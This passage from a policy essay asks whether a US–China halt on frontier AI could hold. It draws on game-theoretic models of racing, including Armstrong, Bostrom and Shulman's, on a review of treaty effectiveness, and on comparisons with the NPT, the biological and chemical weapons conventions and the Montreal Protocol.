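Speeches and votes for general resolutions are weak evidence, because a government that intends to race can still make those speeches and cast those votes. A sacrifice that its rival can see would be more convincing. The United States and China could begin by publishing one text of the Shenzhen understanding, in English and Chinese, that specifies which military decisions need a human and what that person must do. The safety channel will prove useful if one government uses it to report an embarrassing accident at its own laboratory before the other finds out.

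The expert group on autonomous weapons is due to finish in 2028. If the United States and Russia then accept a binding protocol with real prohibitions, the 2026 dispute will look like a delay. If they block it again after the experts have agreed on definitions, it will be very hard to blame the failure on a lack of shared concepts.

For frontier AI, the clearest sign would be an exchange in which both powers gave something up. Washington might relax some chip controls in return for inspections of the data centres that received the chips, and accept similar inspections at home. Each government might also postpone a training run it was ready to start and let the other's experts confirm the delay. If both governments considered the inspection methods reliable and talks on such terms still broke down over free speech or religion, that would be good evidence that values were the obstacle after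 all.

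## Do binding agreements hold when states compete?

A government that signs a halt may later find that it would gain by breaking the agreement. A small model with invented scores shows when this would happen and what could prevent it.

### Two states, one choice

Two states decide at the same time whether to halt or build. If both halt, each scores 0. If only one builds, it gains 4 and its rival loses 4. If both build, each gains 1, because the technology is useful but neither gets ahead. If either state builds, there is a chance *p* of a disaster in which both lose 20 instead.

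A lone builder scores 4 with probability 1 − *p* and −20 with probability *p*, which averages 4(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 4 − 24*p*. The same arithmetic gives the other average scores:

| | Rival halts | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state halts | 0 | −4 − 16*p* |
| This state builds | 4 − 24*p* | 1 − 21*p* |

A state should build if its rival does, unless disaster is certain, because a state that halts alone would fall behind and still face the same risk. If its rival halts, its best choice depends on *p*.

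If *p* is below 1/21 (about 4.8%), both states expect to gain from a race, so neither has a reason to sign a halt. Between 1/21 and 1/6 (about 16.7%), both would be better off if both halted, but each would do better still by building while the other halted, which is the prisoner's dilemma in RAND's model. Above 1/6, even a lone builder expects to lose, so each state will halt if it is sure that the other will.

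Verification and punishment matter most when *p* lies between 1/21 and 1/6. Inspections deter cheating only if someone responds to the violations they find. When *p* is 10%, a state that builds in secret expects to gain 1.6, but it expects to lose 1.1 if inspectors catch it early and its rival starts building too. Cheating therefore has no expected benefit if inspectors have at least a 59% chance of catching it. When *p* is 5%, the required chance rises to 98%, but an extra penalty of 5 for caught cheaters would lower it to 36%.

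When the risk is above 1/6, the states mainly need assurance. At a risk of 20%, a state expects to lose 7.2 if it halts alone and 3.2 if it joins the race. It should therefore halt only if it is at least 83% sure that its rival will too. Inspections could provide that confidence without penalties, since neither state wants to cheat.

Disagreement about *p* can undermine an agreement that one side badly wants. Suppose one government puts the risk at 3% and the other at 20%. The first expects to gain from a race, so it builds. The second expects the race to be ruinous, but it builds too because halting alone looks even worse. The second could offer the first a payment worth 1 to halt, and both would expect to do better than in a race. But the first would still be tempted to take the payment and build in secret.

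The thresholds depend on the invented scores. If the loss from a disaster were scored at 200 instead of 20, they would fall to about 0.5% and 2%, and a government that put the risk at 5% would no longer want to build alone. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker with one chance to choose. In reality, governments can watch each other and respond, which helps an agreement last when each violation brings a small gain, but helps much less if one violation could give the cheater a permanent lead.

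### When the race itself raises the risk

The model also assumes that a hurried race is no more dangerous than a single careful project. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops that assumption. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

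Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1, so a close race makes it reckless. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

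| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the danger even without a treaty, while having more teams increases it in this case. Surprisingly, knowing the teams' relative positions also increases the danger, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks than one that knows a rival is just behind it.

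Nobody in the model has agreed to stop, so this is not a strong argument against inspections. An inspector who confirms that a rival has halted gives a government a reason to stay halted, but may also give it a reason to hurry by revealing how close the rival came to a breakthrough. That is a further argument for methods that check compliance without exposing secrets, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also make trust harder to build.

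Their result also makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely. Suppose a lone project carries a 3% risk but a race carries 10%. In the two-state model, both governments would then want a mutual halt, because each would expect to lose 1.1 in a race. Yet each could expect to gain about 3.3 by building alone, so a government could sincerely want a treaty and still have a strong reason to break it.

### What studies of treaties have found

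In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies in the broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work. Two of the reviewers summarise the results in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman). Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect overall, and a few seemed to do harm. For instance, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments gained prestige by signing it and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

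Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature the reviewers found that might make treaties more effective. They defined enforcement as penalties set out in advance, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This suggests that inspections alone may not maintain a halt, which fits the two-state model, where detection helps against a tempted state only if it leads to consequences.

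Poirier told the magazine Nautilus that trade treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement clauses. One plausible reason is that a country can answer a new tariff with one of its own. Likewise, if one state broke a halt on AI work, another could resume its own. But a secret AI project, unlike a tariff, might give a state a lead that retaliation could not undo.

Poirier also said that treaties negotiated by about five countries or fewer seemed to do better than those with hundreds of parties. That favours starting with the United States and China, despite the case for giving every country a say. Studies also found that treaties had larger effects around the time of signing than after they came into force. If negotiations and publicity cause much of the effect, a halt that has to last for years can't rely on those early gains.

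The review's method has serious limits. Only 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and they covered 53 treaties out of more than 250,000. The reviewers converted different outcomes, such as child labour and trade flows, to a common statistical scale. This makes them comparable but shows little about how much a treaty mattered in practice. The reviewers also acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously. They did plan the enforcement comparison in advance, in the protocol *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so they are less likely to have picked out that finding afterwards.

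States choose which treaties to join, which makes a treaty's effect hard to judge. A country that never wanted a weapon loses nothing by renouncing it, and its good behaviour then makes the treaty look effective. Governments willing to accept penalties may also be those that already meant to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both attract states that would have complied anyway and restrain them later.

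In a conference paper, the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow points out that states often punish violations of security treaties with sanctions or military attack, even when the treaties provide for neither. But the punishing states decide whom to target, so similar violations may have very different consequences.

### Four treaties compared

Four well-known cases show more of how agreements succeed and fail than an average can.

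| Treaty | Can others detect cheating? | Substitutes for what states give up | Cost of complying | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Often, because making bomb fuel needs special plants | An ally's protection, plus civilian nuclear power | High for states with armed enemies | Sanctions or attack, if other states choose |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Rarely, and it has no inspectors | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Low for most states | Complaints to the Security Council, where five states have vetoes |
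| Chemical Weapons Convention | Often, through inspections of stocks and factories | Conventional weapons | Moderate, since destroying old stocks took decades | Loss of rights, trade limits, referral to the UN |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, by sampling the air | Less harmful chemicals | Modest, and aid helped poorer states | Trade limits on states outside it |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for denying a dangerous technology to most of the world. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew from the treaty three years before its first test.

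But inspectors have missed a good deal. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than enough for one weapon. States then strengthened the inspections, and 133 countries have accepted a protocol that goes further. Even so, inspectors largely missed a Syrian site that Israel bombed in 2007.

It is harder to say whether the treaty caused the restraint. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the others found mixed results or no significant link. In the most careful attempt, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65%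 for non-members. If those rates held for 20 years, about 20% of members and 75% of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point. Hidden differences between the groups could explain some of this gap, since governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide their intentions.

Using force to enforce the NPT may now be weakening it, because a state that expects to be bombed even if it admits inspectors has less reason to admit them. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear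 facilities. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of Iran's parliament debated leaving the treaty in November. Ten days later, a senior member said parliament would quickly pass an exit law if the leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a state can cheat when a treaty has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's true size only when scientists defected. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.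 Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Such mistrust can keep a race going even after one side has stopped, as the United States did in 1969.

Thousands of people kept the Soviet bioweapons program secret for well over a decade, which weakens the claim by Scher and colleagues that a large project would be hard to conceal because many people would know about it. But a large AI project would be easier to spot from outside than a bioweapons program, since a plant that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines.

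The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar dual-use problem, since many poisons have industrial uses, but negotiators gave it inspectors. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. States accepted this destruction more easily because their armies had other weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but used sarin again in 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigation, and the convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

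The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* recounts how 24 countries negotiated it in 1987, rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world followed by 2010. The protocol has eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, air samples helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

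Few governments had much to gain by cheating on the Montreal Protocol. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricted, and American officials calculated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. The protocol is therefore weak evidence about whether countries would keep agreements that require them to give up a large advantage.

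### Which of these does AI resemble?

AI has some of the features that helped the NPT and the Montreal Protocol. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, much as a few companies made most CFCs, and large training runs need buildings that are hard to hide. A frontier AI disaster could also harm the state that caused it, as ozone loss does. If leaders considered that danger great enough, neither power would want to build frontier AI if the other did not, and a halt might depend more on assuring each side that the other had stopped than on punishing violations.

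In other ways, AI is closer to biological weapons. It is dual-use and easy to copy, and violators may need ever smaller facilities. Existing models and specialised medical AI could provide some of the benefits lost in a halt, but nothing can fully substitute for more capable general AI. Complying could mean giving up more, economically and militarily, than in any of the four cases.

Enforcement may also take too long. A few years of illegal CFC production can slow the ozone layer's recovery, but inspectors still have time to stop it. If superintelligence let its owner dominate everyone else, sanctions that took a year might come too late. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which are worth more if states with and without advanced AI keep trading. A government that expected to dominate its trading partners would care less about its reputation with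 them.

The four treaties also provide little evidence that anyone can enforce a ban against a great power. The NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention without facing a formal penalty, and Russia shielded Syria from UN sanctions over its use of chemical weapons. An AI halt would have to restrain the United States and China.

Agreements between rival powers have sometimes lasted long enough to be useful. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships, including ones not yet built, for about 14 years, though some parties violated or evaded its limits and Japan eventually withdrew. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years before the United States left in 2002. The later New START treaty on nuclear arsenals included inspections, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty has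 since expired. This record offers some hope for an AI halt meant to gain ten years for safety research, but not for a permanent prohibition.

### What compliance would have to look like

A limited agreement could provide better evidence than any historical comparison. The United States and China might agree to cap their largest training runs for two years and admit each other's inspectors. Researchers would need to know what each side had planned beforehand, or they would face the same problem as with the NPT. They could learn this fairly well from chip orders and electricity contracts signed before the talks. The agreement would probably have changed both governments' conduct if they left idle data centres they had already paid to build while companies in other countries kept expanding. It would show very little if they only postponed runs they could not yet have started.

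The agreement would face a harder test if one side made a breakthrough and could take the lead by leaving. If that side still kept to the cap, this would be much stronger evidence that binding agreements hold than two quiet years. The evidence would also be much stronger if a government that violated the agreement opened the site within days and accepted the agreed penalty, and its rival then returned to the agreement. A large secret project that a defector exposed years later would count heavily against binding agreements, as would a violation that inspectors proved promptly but nobody punished.
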